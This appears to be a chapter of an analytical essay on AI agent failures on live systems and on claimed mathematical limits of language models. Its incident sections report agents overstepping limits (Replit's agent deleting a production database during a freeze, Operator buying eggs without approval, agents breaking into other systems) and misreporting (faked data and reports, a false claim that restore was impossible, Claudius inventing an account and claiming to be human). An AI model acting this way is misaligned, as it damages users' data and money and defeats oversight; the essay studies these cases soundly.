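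## What went wrong when agents failed on live systems?

When an agent fails a benchmark task, researchers can read the full record of the run. Failures on live systems do real damage, but outsiders usually have less evidence to study, perhaps some screenshots, a journalist's notes and a company statement. From these they can often tell what happened but not why.

Five explanations come up repeatedly. The agent may have chosen the wrong action because it did not understand what the action would do, because it lacked a fact, or because an instruction had dropped out of its context. The other two, excessive permissions and the lack of a check before an irreversible step, explain why the wrong choice did damage. A company can therefore fix the permissions without learning why the agent chose wrongly.

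With a full record, engineers could find out more by copying the system, restoring the agent's context to just before the error, and running that step many times with one thing changed.

| Possible cause | What to do | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| No grasp of consequences | Give the model all the relevant facts in a separate conversation and ask what the command will do | The prediction is wrong |
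| Missing information | Add the missing fact to the context | The agent stops making the error |
| Instruction lost from context | Look for the instruction, and put it back if it has gone | It had gone, and the agent follows it once it is back |
| Excessive permissions | Compare the agent's access with what the task needed | The task didn't need the access that did the damage |
| No check before an irreversible act | Trace what happened between the command and its execution | Nothing could have stopped the command |

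The model might also predict the result correctly, have the facts and the instruction in its context, and still issue the command, which would mean it failed to use what it knew. None of the accounts below includes such a replay, so we have to infer the causes from the circumstances.

### Orders that did not hold

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit sells "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program in plain language and the agent writes it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, then found that it had deleted his database.

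Lemkin had declared a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission. According to Fortune (2025), the deletion erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent wrote that this was "a catastrophic failure on my part" and that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty. It also wrote that Lemkin couldn't restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked.

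SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that Replit at that time used a single database for both development and live customers, which Lemkin's team hadn't realised, and that the agent had direct access to it. The freeze was only a request in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's architecture had no way to enforce it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data during development work and wrote that this should never be possible. The agent therefore clearly had excessive permissions, and there was evidently no effective check before it ran the destructive command.

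It is harder to say why the agent issued the command. It may have lacked the information that the data were live, and rebuilding a development database that looks empty is routine. But the freeze ruled out changes to both development and live databases, so this can't be the whole explanation. The instruction to freeze changes might have dropped out of the context, because Lemkin's team had put in over 100 hours by then and the harness may have condensed the earlier steps. On 20 July Lemkin reported that the agent had broken a freeze again, in their first exchange of the day. If he had ordered the freeze in that session, a long context can't explain the second violation, but it's unclear from his post whether he had.

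The eleven warnings in capital letters, the best-known detail of the case, also don't prove that the freeze was in the model's context when it deleted the data, because it is uncertain what they were about. SaaStr connects them with code changes during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin on them just after describing another of his complaints, that the agent had made up a database of 4,000 fictional people.

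The false claim about restoring the data is easier to explain. SaaStr says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. Replit stated in its quick-start guide that a rollback also reverts database changes, as the technology news site The Stack pointed out. The agent apparently lacked this information, but gave a confident answer instead of saying that it didn't know. This was potentially the more harmful of the two errors, because Lemkin could have lost the data for good if he had believed the claim.

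Replit responded within days. It separated development databases from live ones, improved the restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent but it can't change anything. SaaStr welcomed most of this but noted that a planning mode doesn't enforce a freeze on an agent that is working.

The second case involved much less money and a much shorter task. In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), the columnist Geoffrey Fowler describes testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. He also logged it in to grocery delivery services, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

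Operator first found eggs for \$5.99 at a shop with a minimum order of \$20. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it moved on to Instacart, and he left his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for \$13.19, and the tip, delivery and other charges brought the total to \$31.43. After the purchase, Operator reported a total of \$19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees.

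Operator bought the eggs without asking, which broke OpenAI's own rule. Futurism quotes the company's announcement that Operator should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* adds that the company trained it to hand control to the user for logins and payment details. Fowler's card was already on file, so there may have been no payment details to enter and no reason to hand over control, but the approval rule still applied.

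The agent is unlikely to have lost the instruction, since the whole task took less than ten minutes. Missing information doesn't explain much either, because the request to find eggs was in the conversation. There was some ambiguity, since Fowler had asked for eggs that could be delivered, and adding items to a basket to see the final price involves most of the steps of placing an order. Still, a person doing this as a favour would almost certainly have stopped before paying.

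Operator may have been pattern matching, carrying on with a familiar sequence after the instruction had ended. Online grocery shopping usually finishes with an order, and OpenAI's launch post suggests restocking groceries on Instacart as a task to repeat. One purchase can't establish that explanation, however. A better test would be to repeat the request at many shops, with and without a saved card and with "find" replaced by "compare prices for", and count how often Operator buys something. OpenAI told Fowler it was examining why Operator "occasionally" failed to ask for confirmation, which suggests that the test would find more purchases. The company also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests.

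The choice of eggs is easier to defend than the purchase, because reaching the \$20 minimum at the first shop would have taken four cartons, or \$23.96 before fees. Operator's wrong total looks like trouble reading the screen, which Fowler also saw when he asked it for a cheaper internet plan. It told him about one for \$13 a month, but the page said that the plan cost \$13 less than his current one. Operator had missed the minus sign. When he asked for the full price with taxes and fees, it gave the right total and reported that the price would later go up by \$16.

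### Wrong rules from an official source

New York City's business chatbot only gave advice, so it could do damage only if somebody followed that advice. The city launched it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI services, to give business owners trusted information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, asked it questions that a business owner or landlord might have. Their article, which HackerNoon reprinted as *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), found that following much of the chatbot's advice would be illegal.

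The bot said landlords didn't have to accept tenants with housing vouchers, restaurants could refuse cash, and employers could take a share of workers' tips. It also suggested that funeral homes could hide their prices. The answers sounded authoritative and often came without the links that the page told users to check.

The bot might have made these errors by giving answers that are right in much of the United States but wrong locally. In many parts of the country a landlord may refuse vouchers and a shop may refuse cash, so a model that missed the local rule would give these replies. This doesn't explain the funeral answer, because the Federal Trade Commission has outlawed hiding funeral prices nationwide. Brick Underground, a New York property site, quotes the computer scientist Zhou Yu on two other possible causes. The system may fail to match a question to the right page, or the model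 may make up an answer. The city could tell these apart by checking which pages the system retrieved for each reply. If the bot had the voucher rule in its context and still answered wrongly, missing information wouldn't explain the error.

Rabanser and colleagues write in their preprint on reliability that ten journalists in this case got different incorrect answers to the same question. But according to The Markup's article, ten members of staff asked whether buildings had to accept housing vouchers, and all ten got the same wrong "no", although the bot had once given a reporter the right answer. The difference matters to anyone who checks an answer by asking again, because the identical replies point to a mostly systematic error that repetition wouldn't have exposed.

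The city first responded by making the disclaimer more prominent. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the page now warned people not to use the answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the bot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it said yes. Probably nobody had added the warning to the bot's context, in which case it answered wrongly because it lacked that information. The bot's answers also changed. On 11 April it told Brick Underground that it didn't know whether landlords had to accept vouchers. That was much better than a wrong answer, though still less useful than the right one.

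The problems continued after these repairs. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found in December that the bot was still in testing and didn't give consistently accurate answers, even though the city had extended it to government services in general. A month later the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

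### A shop that sold below cost

Anthropic's Project Vend is better documented than most cases because it was an experiment from the start. In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes a shop with a fridge and a tablet for payment, which the agent, called Claudius, managed for about a month.

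In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes from Claudius's instructions. Claudius was to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, without ordering far more than the machine could hold. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system.

The shop run by the agent Claudius lost money. In *Can AI run a successful vending business?*, Becker reports that Claudius gave excessive discounts, managed its stock badly and asked customers to send payments to an account it had made up, although a real one existed. Anthropic adds that its employees goaded Claudius into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that Claudius once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

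Permissions can't be the main cause, because a shopkeeper has to be able to set prices. Claudius may have invented the account because the real address wasn't in its context at that moment. When it agreed to the discounts, it may not have had the purchase price of the cubes, or it may have had the price and failed to work out that the sale would lose money. It may also have worked this out and still agreed, because the latest message in its context came from a customer who wanted a lower price. Preference training could contribute to that, since people tend to prefer agreeable replies.

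Andon Labs could have distinguished these possibilities by having Claudius write down the purchase price and expected profit before every sale. If it wrote "loss of \$20" and sold anyway, it did not lack information about the consequence, but if it wrote "profit of \$20" before a losing sale, it needed better records or arithmetic.

Anthropic and Andon Labs instead changed several things for a second phase. They used newer models and put Claudius under an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash, which set business goals and approved strategies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable, though it calls the results of the new hierarchy mixed. As IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes, the newer model came with revised instructions, additional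 tools and new roles, so the results don't show which change helped. But they are evidence against the idea that the first shop failed because no language-model agent could run one at a profit.

In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, capable agents exceeded their authorisation during tests and broke into other organisations' systems. An agent that can do this has a good practical understanding of what its commands do, at least in that area. These failures concern what agents pursue and which limits restrain them, more than whether they understand the situation. Operator's egg purchase is partly the same kind of failure, since it also violated a limit its developer had set.

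### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Many reports about Replit repeated the agent's statement that it had panicked. This statement does not establish the cause, because a language model has no separate memory of the computation behind an earlier command. It generates a plausible account from whatever text the harness has kept in its context, and a person might well write "I panicked" after such a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave a plausible account when it described the school method of addition after adding two numbers in a quite different way.

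An explanation is evidence for one cause over another only if it would be more likely under that cause. Let $A$ be the hypothesis that the freeze had dropped out of the agent's context, $B$ the hypothesis that it was still there, and $e$ the agent's confession that it ignored the freeze. Then

$$\frac{P(A\mid e)}{P(B\mid e)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(e\mid A)}{P(e\mid B)}$$

If the agent would produce a confession nine times out of ten in either case, the last fraction is 1, so the confession does not change the odds.

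There is a good reason to think the fraction was close to 1. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin asking the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question mentions both the freeze and the missing permission, so an agent with no trace of the original order in its context could have read it and confessed to violating that order. Lemkin also asked for an apology email and a rating of the damage on a scale of 100. The agent produced both, but an agent asked to apologize tends to do so whatever happened.

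The same agent was wrong about the restore function, which is another reason to check its statements about itself. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claims instead of relying on them.

An agent's explanation can still be a useful lead. An engineer can check the claim about empty query results, for example, against the database's own records. Any reasoning the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence than its later account, because that text was part of the input that led to the command. It wouldn't be conclusive, since a model may not act on the reasons it has written down.

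### What a list of incidents cannot show

One incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen, and it can expose a missing safeguard, as Lemkin's did. It can't show how often the failure happens. Suppose that people run an agent $n$ times, that a share $f$ of the runs end in a serious failure, and that a share $r$ of those failures become public. The expected number of public incidents is

$$n\,f\,r$$

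If an agent runs 100,000 times, fails once in every 1,000 runs, and 5% of its failures become public, there will be five public incidents. An agent that runs ten million times and fails once in every 100,000 runs will also have five, if the same share becomes public. The second agent's failure rate is a hundred times lower, but someone who only reads the news couldn't tell. For the same reason, a rise in the number of incidents may only mean that more people use agents. Estimating the failure rate $f$ requires repeated tests or complete work records.

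The public accounts rarely give even a rough value for $n$. New York's technology office said in 2024 that its chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, but The Markup's article gives no figure for how many answers were wrong. Fowler's account of about a week with Operator comes closer to a count. He mentions four tasks that it did more or less successfully, including a restaurant booking and the search for a cheaper internet plan, and four that went wrong, including the eggs and a calendar on which it got the date wrong. The sample is very small, and a columnist has good reason to choose tasks that make a story.

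Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who suffers it. Lemkin had a large audience and posted about his project as he worked. Jack Vanlightly, a technology blogger, writes that a few days later he stumbled on another case, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was just trying it out. Other failures can be harder to notice than a deletion. Fowler learned about his eggs from the card company before he saw Operator's report, and The Markup said it was hard to know whether any business had acted on the chatbot's false advice. If an agent put slightly wrong amounts on a thousand invoices, the failure might never appear in an incident list.

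The accounts also lack a human baseline. Engineers delete production databases too, and officials give wrong advice over the telephone. Testing whether Replit's agent was worse than a person would require giving many contractors the same access, the same freeze and the same confusing database. Similarly, the published losses from the first Project Vend shop have no matching results from a human manager who faced the same colleagues asking for cheap tungsten. Anthropic wrote after the first phase that an AI doesn't have to be perfect to be adopted and only has to compete with human performance at a lower cost in some cases. That is a reasonable standard for a lunchroom shop, where losses are small and visible. For a production database, the comparison would also have to cover rare and very expensive mistakes, and a month in one shop is far too short to measure how often an agent or a person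 makes them.

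## Can any of these errors be proved unavoidable?

Benchmarks and incidents show how particular agents behaved. A proof could show that every language model, including those not yet built, must make certain errors. Several papers claim to prove this. The claim most relevant to operations is that agents can neither carry out nor check tasks beyond a fairly modest level of complexity.

### A fixed number of operations

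This claim comes from *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025), by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of SAP, and his son Varin. The paper had not been peer-reviewed when the press reported on it, according to Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

The argument starts from how a transformer processes its input. If the input has $N$ tokens and the model represents each as a list of $d$ numbers, comparing every token with every other takes about $N^2d$ operations. This count depends on the input's length, not its difficulty. Sikka and Sikka measured a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and found that it performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether the user asks it to explain renewable energy or solve an equation. They infer that a model can't correctly do a task that takes more than about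 $N^2d$ operations.

Sikka and Sikka support their argument with the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, if $t_2(n)$ grows sufficiently faster than $t_1(n)$, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in $t_2(n)$ steps but not in $t_1(n)$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. They conclude that whenever a prompt of length $N$ contains a task whose number of steps grows like $n^3$ or faster, with $n<N$, a model or an agent built on it "will unavoidably hallucinate". They also count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident.

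They then extend the argument to checking. The travelling-salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through $n$ cities. Comparing a proposed answer with every alternative means checking $(n-1)!/2$ routes, or about $6\times10^{16}$ for 20 cities. One agent therefore can't verify that another's route is the shortest, and Sikka and Sikka think the same is true of crew schedules, warehouse packing and much of software verification.

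### Testing the argument

The theorem fails on small problems. Multiplying two $n\times n$ matrices by the school method takes $n^3$ multiplications, which is only 27 for $3\times3$ matrices, far fewer than the 109 billion operations measured for the 17-token prompt. The formula $N^2d$ also leaves out most of the model's computation. With $d = 3{,}072$, it gives under 900,000 operations for that prompt. Nearly all of the measured operations come from multiplying by the model's weights, which takes about two operations per weight for each token.

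Large matrices don't rescue it. A prompt that contains two $n\times n$ matrices has at least $2n^2$ tokens, so $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$, which grows faster than $n^3$. One of the paper's main examples is therefore on the wrong side of its own limit. (This doesn't show that a model can multiply large matrices in one pass, only that counting operations can't rule it out.)

The limit also applies to a single pass, which produces one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens makes 10,000 passes, so its total computation grows with the length of its answer. The paper's examples also include listing every string of $k$ tokens from a set of $n$. The list has $n^k$ entries and soon becomes impractically long, but the model performs new computation for every token it writes. Sikka and Sikka put counting these strings in the same class as listing them, although the count is just $n^k$.

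Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe reasoning models overcome the limits. They promise a more rigorous analysis later and give two reasons for now. The first is that each pass can still do only a limited amount of computation, and one step of a task may need more. But a programmer can break any computation into steps that are each as simple as looking up a rule in a table, which is how Alan Turing defined computation. The second reason is that many tasks require far more tokens than a model may use. This is true of tasks where the computation required grows exponentially, and they cite Apple's Tower of Hanoi results in support. But this limit comes from the token budget, which a company can raise.

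*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of reasoning steps lets a transformer solve problems it couldn't solve before. This counts against a fixed limit on what transformers can compute, but it also means that for any given budget of steps, some problem needs slightly more.

In practice, a model usually makes mistakes long before it runs out of steps. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) measured how many steps a task requires by the running time of an ordinary program, and found that models succeeded less often as that time rose. Models also did worse when they reasoned for longer, but they tend to think longer about harder problems, so the paper goes too far in concluding that extra thinking time is an unreliable remedy. Its comparison of speed is more convincing,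 because the programs were far more efficient than the models at the same tasks.

An agent can write such a program in 20 lines of code and have the harness run it. The server's processor then performs the billions of steps, so the number of operations in the model's own passes no longer limits the calculation. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and mention composite systems and more rigorous tools as ways to mitigate the problem. But their theorem covers any "LLM-based agent", as if an agent were only its model. An agent with a code interpreter is a composite system, so their concession removes most of what the theorem claims about agents.

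An opinion piece in the Financial Express defends the Sikkas on this point, arguing that the model still has to decide what to delegate and when, and that a model unable to recognise its own limits may not know when to use a calculator. This is a reasonable worry about actual agents, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because recognising that a sum has 40 digits takes far less computation than working it out. Experiments are needed to show whether a model learns to recognise such cases.

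The appeal to the time-hierarchy theorem has a separate flaw. The theorem proves that some problem requires the extra time, but not that matrix multiplication or route planning does. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply matrices in about $n^{2.81}$ steps, so the number of steps in the school method was never a lower bound on the problem. For the travelling salesman, a method from 1962 finds the shortest route in about $n^22^n$ steps. With 20 cities that is about 400 million steps, which an ordinary laptop can handle in seconds, whereas Sikka and Sikka reach $10^{17}$ only by excluding shortcuts.

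For large numbers of cities, proving that a route is the shortest may be impossible in practice, because nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If so, it is impossible for every computer and every person, which gives no reason to prefer another kind of software to an agent. Transport companies usually need to know only that the route visits every address, that the driver will finish on time, and that the cost is acceptable, not that the route is the shortest. For 20 stops, they can check this with a list of the addresses and 20 additions.

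### One transformer and a transformer in a loop

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish models from agents more carefully in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*. Their standard is the Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. A system is Turing complete if it can do whatever any such machine can do. They ask whether one fixed transformer, allowed to write out its reasoning, can match a given machine on inputs of every length.

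A transformer that stores its numbers to a fixed precision provably can't avoid errors on long enough inputs, even in arithmetic. In the sum $1+1+\dots+1$, each additional 1 changes the right answer, so the model has to tell sums of different lengths apart. With limited precision, the numbers that encode a token's position eventually repeat, and some of the weights that determine how much one token influences another round down to zero. Beyond some length, the model can no longer tell the sums apart.

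With unlimited precision the difficulty is dilution. If two inputs of $n$ tokens differ in one token other than the last, the outputs of a transformer with $L$ layers differ by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where $C$ depends only on the model. With two layers, the fraction falls from about 0.007 at 1,000 tokens to 0.000014 at a million. In arithmetic a single digit can change the answer, so a model can't keep a fixed margin of confidence between the right token and the next best one as the input grows. If the model always takes the likeliest token, however small its margin, this argument doesn't apply. For that case, Qiao and colleagues prove that training has zero probability of producing a perfect match, provided that the number of permitted ways to write out the reasoning grows slowly enough with the length of the input. They leave open whether an unlimited-precision transformer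 could be Turing complete without such conditions.

All of these limits concern inputs of unlimited length. For any fixed maximum length, earlier theorists had shown how to build a transformer that matches a given machine. The new theorems don't specify a length at which a commercial model starts to fail, so an accountant can't use them to determine whether an agent will add up this month's invoices correctly.

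The limits no longer apply once the transformer runs in a loop with a memory. In the agent that Qiao and colleagues define, one transformer decides whether to stop, another carries out the next step, and simple tools read from and write to the memory. Each cycle reproduces one step of a Turing machine, so a computation of $t$ steps takes at most $t+1$ decisions. Limited precision is enough because each cycle reads and writes only a little. The result is an existence proof with weights constructed by hand for a particular machine, so it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such weights.

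They measured how much that matters by giving three models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between one and 30 operations. Each model answered in a single response in one setting and worked as an agent in the other, choosing one operation at a time and calculating its result. The agent's tools only copied text in and out of memory. With 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher, depending on the model. On short expressions, the agent sometimes did no better or did worse, because each additional step was another chance to make a mistake.

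| GLM-4.5-Air | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Output cut off or in the wrong format | 11 | 90 |

The agent's architecture can in theory compute anything computable, but the agent still got one expression in six wrong. Of its mathematical errors, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation and 66 from miscalculating a single operation. No theorem about computing power applies to mistakes like these, because the model was clearly able to perform each step.

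### A truth built to contradict every model

The most general impossibility claim is that every language model hallucinates, whatever its design and training. In 2024 three researchers at the National University of Singapore published a proof based on Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, the proof shows that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn".

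The proof starts by putting all models in a list, which is possible because each is a program of finite length. It then lists all prompts and defines the right answer to each one so that it differs from what certain models reply. Suppose, for illustration, that every answer is a whole number. Let the right answer to prompt $j$ be the smallest number that none of the models 0 to $j$ gives:

| | Prompt 0 | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
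|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Right answer, by construction | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Model 0 is wrong on every prompt, model 1 is wrong on every prompt from number 1 onwards, and so on. Each model therefore makes infinitely many errors. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that one version of the theorem covers any set of models that a program can list, which includes every currently proposed model that runs in a reasonable time.

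The mathematics is sound, but the right answers in the last row are whatever the models didn't say, rather than facts about anything, so the proof doesn't support the statement about the real world. The proof also applies to every other computer program, including the accounting software an agent might replace.

Some questions that no program can always answer are about something real. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to predict whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show that a model must err on infinitely many inputs. A system can abstain from such questions, and *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) uses classical computability theory to describe the drawback. No program that always replies can correctly separate all the programs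 that finish and print "yes" from those that finish and print "no", so a system that never gives a wrong answer must abstain on some questions that have a right one. In practice, an engineer who wants to know whether a script will finish usually sets a time limit.

Shi and colleagues also argue that retrieval, which means looking up information in an outside source, gives an "absolute escape" from hallucination. Their proof models the source as an oracle and defines the truth as whatever the oracle replies, so a model that copies the reply is correct by definition. Company documentation, however, can be wrong. A page that describes old_logs as obsolete could be two years out of date, and an agent that relied on it would delete the wrong files. Their argument about capacity is more useful. A model with a finite number of weights can't store unlimited detail that follows no pattern, such as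 the purpose of every folder on every server in the world, so retrieval does help with such details.

### Infinitely many errors, almost never

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) concludes from the infinite number of errors that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This confuses how many inputs cause errors with how often errors occur. Suppose that prompt 1 makes up half of all requests, prompt 2 a quarter, prompt 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt after the twentieth fails on infinitely many prompts, but on only about one request in a million.

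The same paper argues that a second model can't eliminate the first one's hallucinations because the theorem applies to the second model too. It can't eliminate all of them, but it is still a useful checker if it is right in enough of the cases where the first model is wrong, and the theorem has no bearing on how often that happens.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn the point about frequency into a theorem. They accept the diagonal result and even prove a stronger version of it. They then show that a training method exists for which, with enough data, the probability of a hallucination is as close to zero as one likes. This holds for any set of right answers and any distribution of prompts, under these conditions:

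- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts the model will meet in use.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable.
- Every prompt has at least one acceptable answer, which depends on the prompt alone.
- The amount of training data is sufficient. To know in advance how much that is, one also needs some information about how long prompts tend to be.

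The proof uses a training method called Rote Memorizer, which stores every prompt with its answer and returns an empty reply to any prompt it hasn't seen. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the prompts. For messages of up to 20 characters, using only 26 letters and the space, the formula requires more than $10^{30}$ examples. Suzuki and colleagues present the method as a tool for the proof and don't recommend it for practical use. They also show that, without further assumptions about language, no method can work with much less data in the worst case.

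This decisively answers the diagonal argument. That argument allows an error rate of almost zero, so if a model hallucinates often enough to cause trouble, the cause must lie in its data, its training or the method it uses. The theorem gives much less assurance that models will reach such a low rate in practice, because its conditions are so demanding. The proof also shows that a low error rate is weak evidence of understanding. Rote Memorizer is pure pattern matching, and it succeeds because nearly every common prompt appears in its training data. It would miss an input such as a familiar-looking server with one unusual fact.

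Another line of theory finds that avoiding errors can be easier than one might expect. In a 2024 model of language generation, an algorithm sees more and more sentences of an unknown language, drawn from a known list of candidate languages, and must produce new sentences of that language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) recounts that if the list is countable, the algorithm can always reach a point after which it makes no more errors, even where identifying the language would be impossible. This is encouraging for producing valid text, but an agent must also choose a command that is right for the server it is working on, and most valid commands are not.

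(The bound on base models by Kalai and colleagues is a different type of result. It concerns how often errors occur, and a model can avoid it by abstaining.)

### What next-token training can miss

Critics of next-token prediction could accept all of this and still argue that the training objective prevents models from learning to plan. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan tested this with a puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead from a central point. The model receives a list of the connections and the name of one endpoint, and has to give the path from the centre to that endpoint. Only the first step is difficult, because the paths look alike at the centre, so the model has to trace the right one back from the endpoint.

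During training, the model receives the correct path up to each point and predicts the next point. After the first step, it can look up which point is connected to the previous one, so it learns this shortcut and gets almost no training signal for the first step, which requires planning. Bachmann and Nagarajan reported that the models failed completely.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, found that the failure is real but partial. They asked only for the first step and did not let the models write out any reasoning. They counted a model as succeeding at a given path length if it did detectably better than guessing, even slightly, for at least one number of paths.

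| Model and training | Longest path |
|---|---|
| Small transformer, trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, trained further on paths of one length | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 steps |
| Best further-trained model, tested on longer paths than it trained on | 8 steps |
| Models that learned to write out the steps | 20 steps, the longest tried |

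Scaling from 1.6 million weights to GPT-4o added only two steps to what a model could discover in training. The table also shows that a network can represent longer solutions than it can discover in training. Models trained on six-step paths never did better than guessing, but models trained on five-step paths could handle six, seven and eight. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which small transformers learned at least 15 steps by training on short and long paths together. When a model gets credit only for a complete solution, and nothing in its training resembles a partial one, the training signal gives it little to build on.

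Writing out the steps removed the problem after 20 training updates. An agent that reasons before each command has the same advantage. An operator who switches reasoning off to save time or money should expect worse results wherever a command's effects pass through a long chain of services. However, the step counts don't carry over directly to real systems, which usually have some local clues, because the puzzle has none.

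A December 2025 proof in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) has the opposite emphasis. It addresses whether a model that only minimises its next-token loss also gets longer passages right. The proof uses a distinguisher, a small program that reads a document up to some point and then the next $k$ tokens, and classifies those tokens as coming from the model or the original text. Its advantage is the difference between how often it flags the model's continuations and how often it flags the real ones.

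The central step is that a distinguisher with advantage $\alpha$ can be used to improve the model. Making the continuations it flags less likely lowers the average loss per token by at least

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

So if a slightly larger model can't lower the loss by that much, no such distinguisher exists. With $k=100$ and an advantage of 0.1, the amount is 0.000025. Tiny improvements in average loss can therefore correspond to noticeable improvements in whole passages, including multi-step derivations if a small program can check them. This means next-token training can teach a model more than which word tends to follow which.

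The theorem still allows failures in unusual cases, because the advantage, like the loss, is an average. If one document in 100,000 describes a full disk with a stalled backup, a model could continue all of those documents wrongly and no distinguisher would gain an advantage above 0.00001 from them. The test also always starts from a real document, whereas an agent continues from a context that may contain its own mistakes. And what the model matches is the training text, including whatever is wrong or missing in it.

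The proof also has technical limits. It is for recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer, and it assumes that training finds the lowest loss available. The theorem guarantees a network of manageable size, but the bound on the network's running time grows exponentially with $k$. That would be long enough to try every possible continuation, so the theorem doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's own example of something next-token predictors can't do. To complete "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", a model has to factor the number, and nobody knows a fast way to do this for very large numbers. A program that could write the sentence in any order would pick two primes and multiply them. Checking a proposed answer also requires only a multiplication, so verification takes much less computation than the task, unlike in the Sikkas' examples.

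### Which limits an operator will meet

Whether a theorem matters to an operational agent depends on the job.

| Job | Relevant result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prove that a delivery route is the shortest possible | Cost of the travelling-salesman problem | Hard for any computer when there are many stops, but checking that a route is acceptable is easy |
| Predict whether any given script will finish | The halting problem | No program is always right, so set a time limit |
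| Add up thousands of invoices in one response | Limits of a single transformer | Errors become likely well before any proved limit, so run a program |
| Choose a command at once when its effects pass through many services | Failure to discover long plans | Let the agent write out the chain first |
| Know what every folder is for without looking | Finite capacity | Look it up |
| Decide whether to delete old_logs | None of the above | The agent needs a fact about this server |

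The decision about old_logs takes almost no computation and has a definite answer, which the agent can find with one command. No theorem in this section implies that an agent must get it wrong.

A much simpler argument does prove that some errors are unavoidable if the agent doesn't look. Take all the servers that would give the agent exactly the same context, and let $\pi$ be the share on which deleting the folder is right. The agent can't treat these servers differently except by chance. If it deletes with probability $a$, its error rate is

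$$a(1-\pi)+(1-a)\pi\;\ge\;\min(\pi,\,1-\pi)$$

If the folder is junk on 95 of every 100 such servers, any agent that decides without checking further will be wrong at least 5% of the time. Neither a larger model nor an experienced engineer could do better with the same information. Suzuki and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that the right answer depends on the prompt alone. The agent can lower this bound by checking when the newest file in the folder was last modified, because that helps distinguish the servers where the database is still writing to the folder.

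## What lowers the error rate, and by how much?

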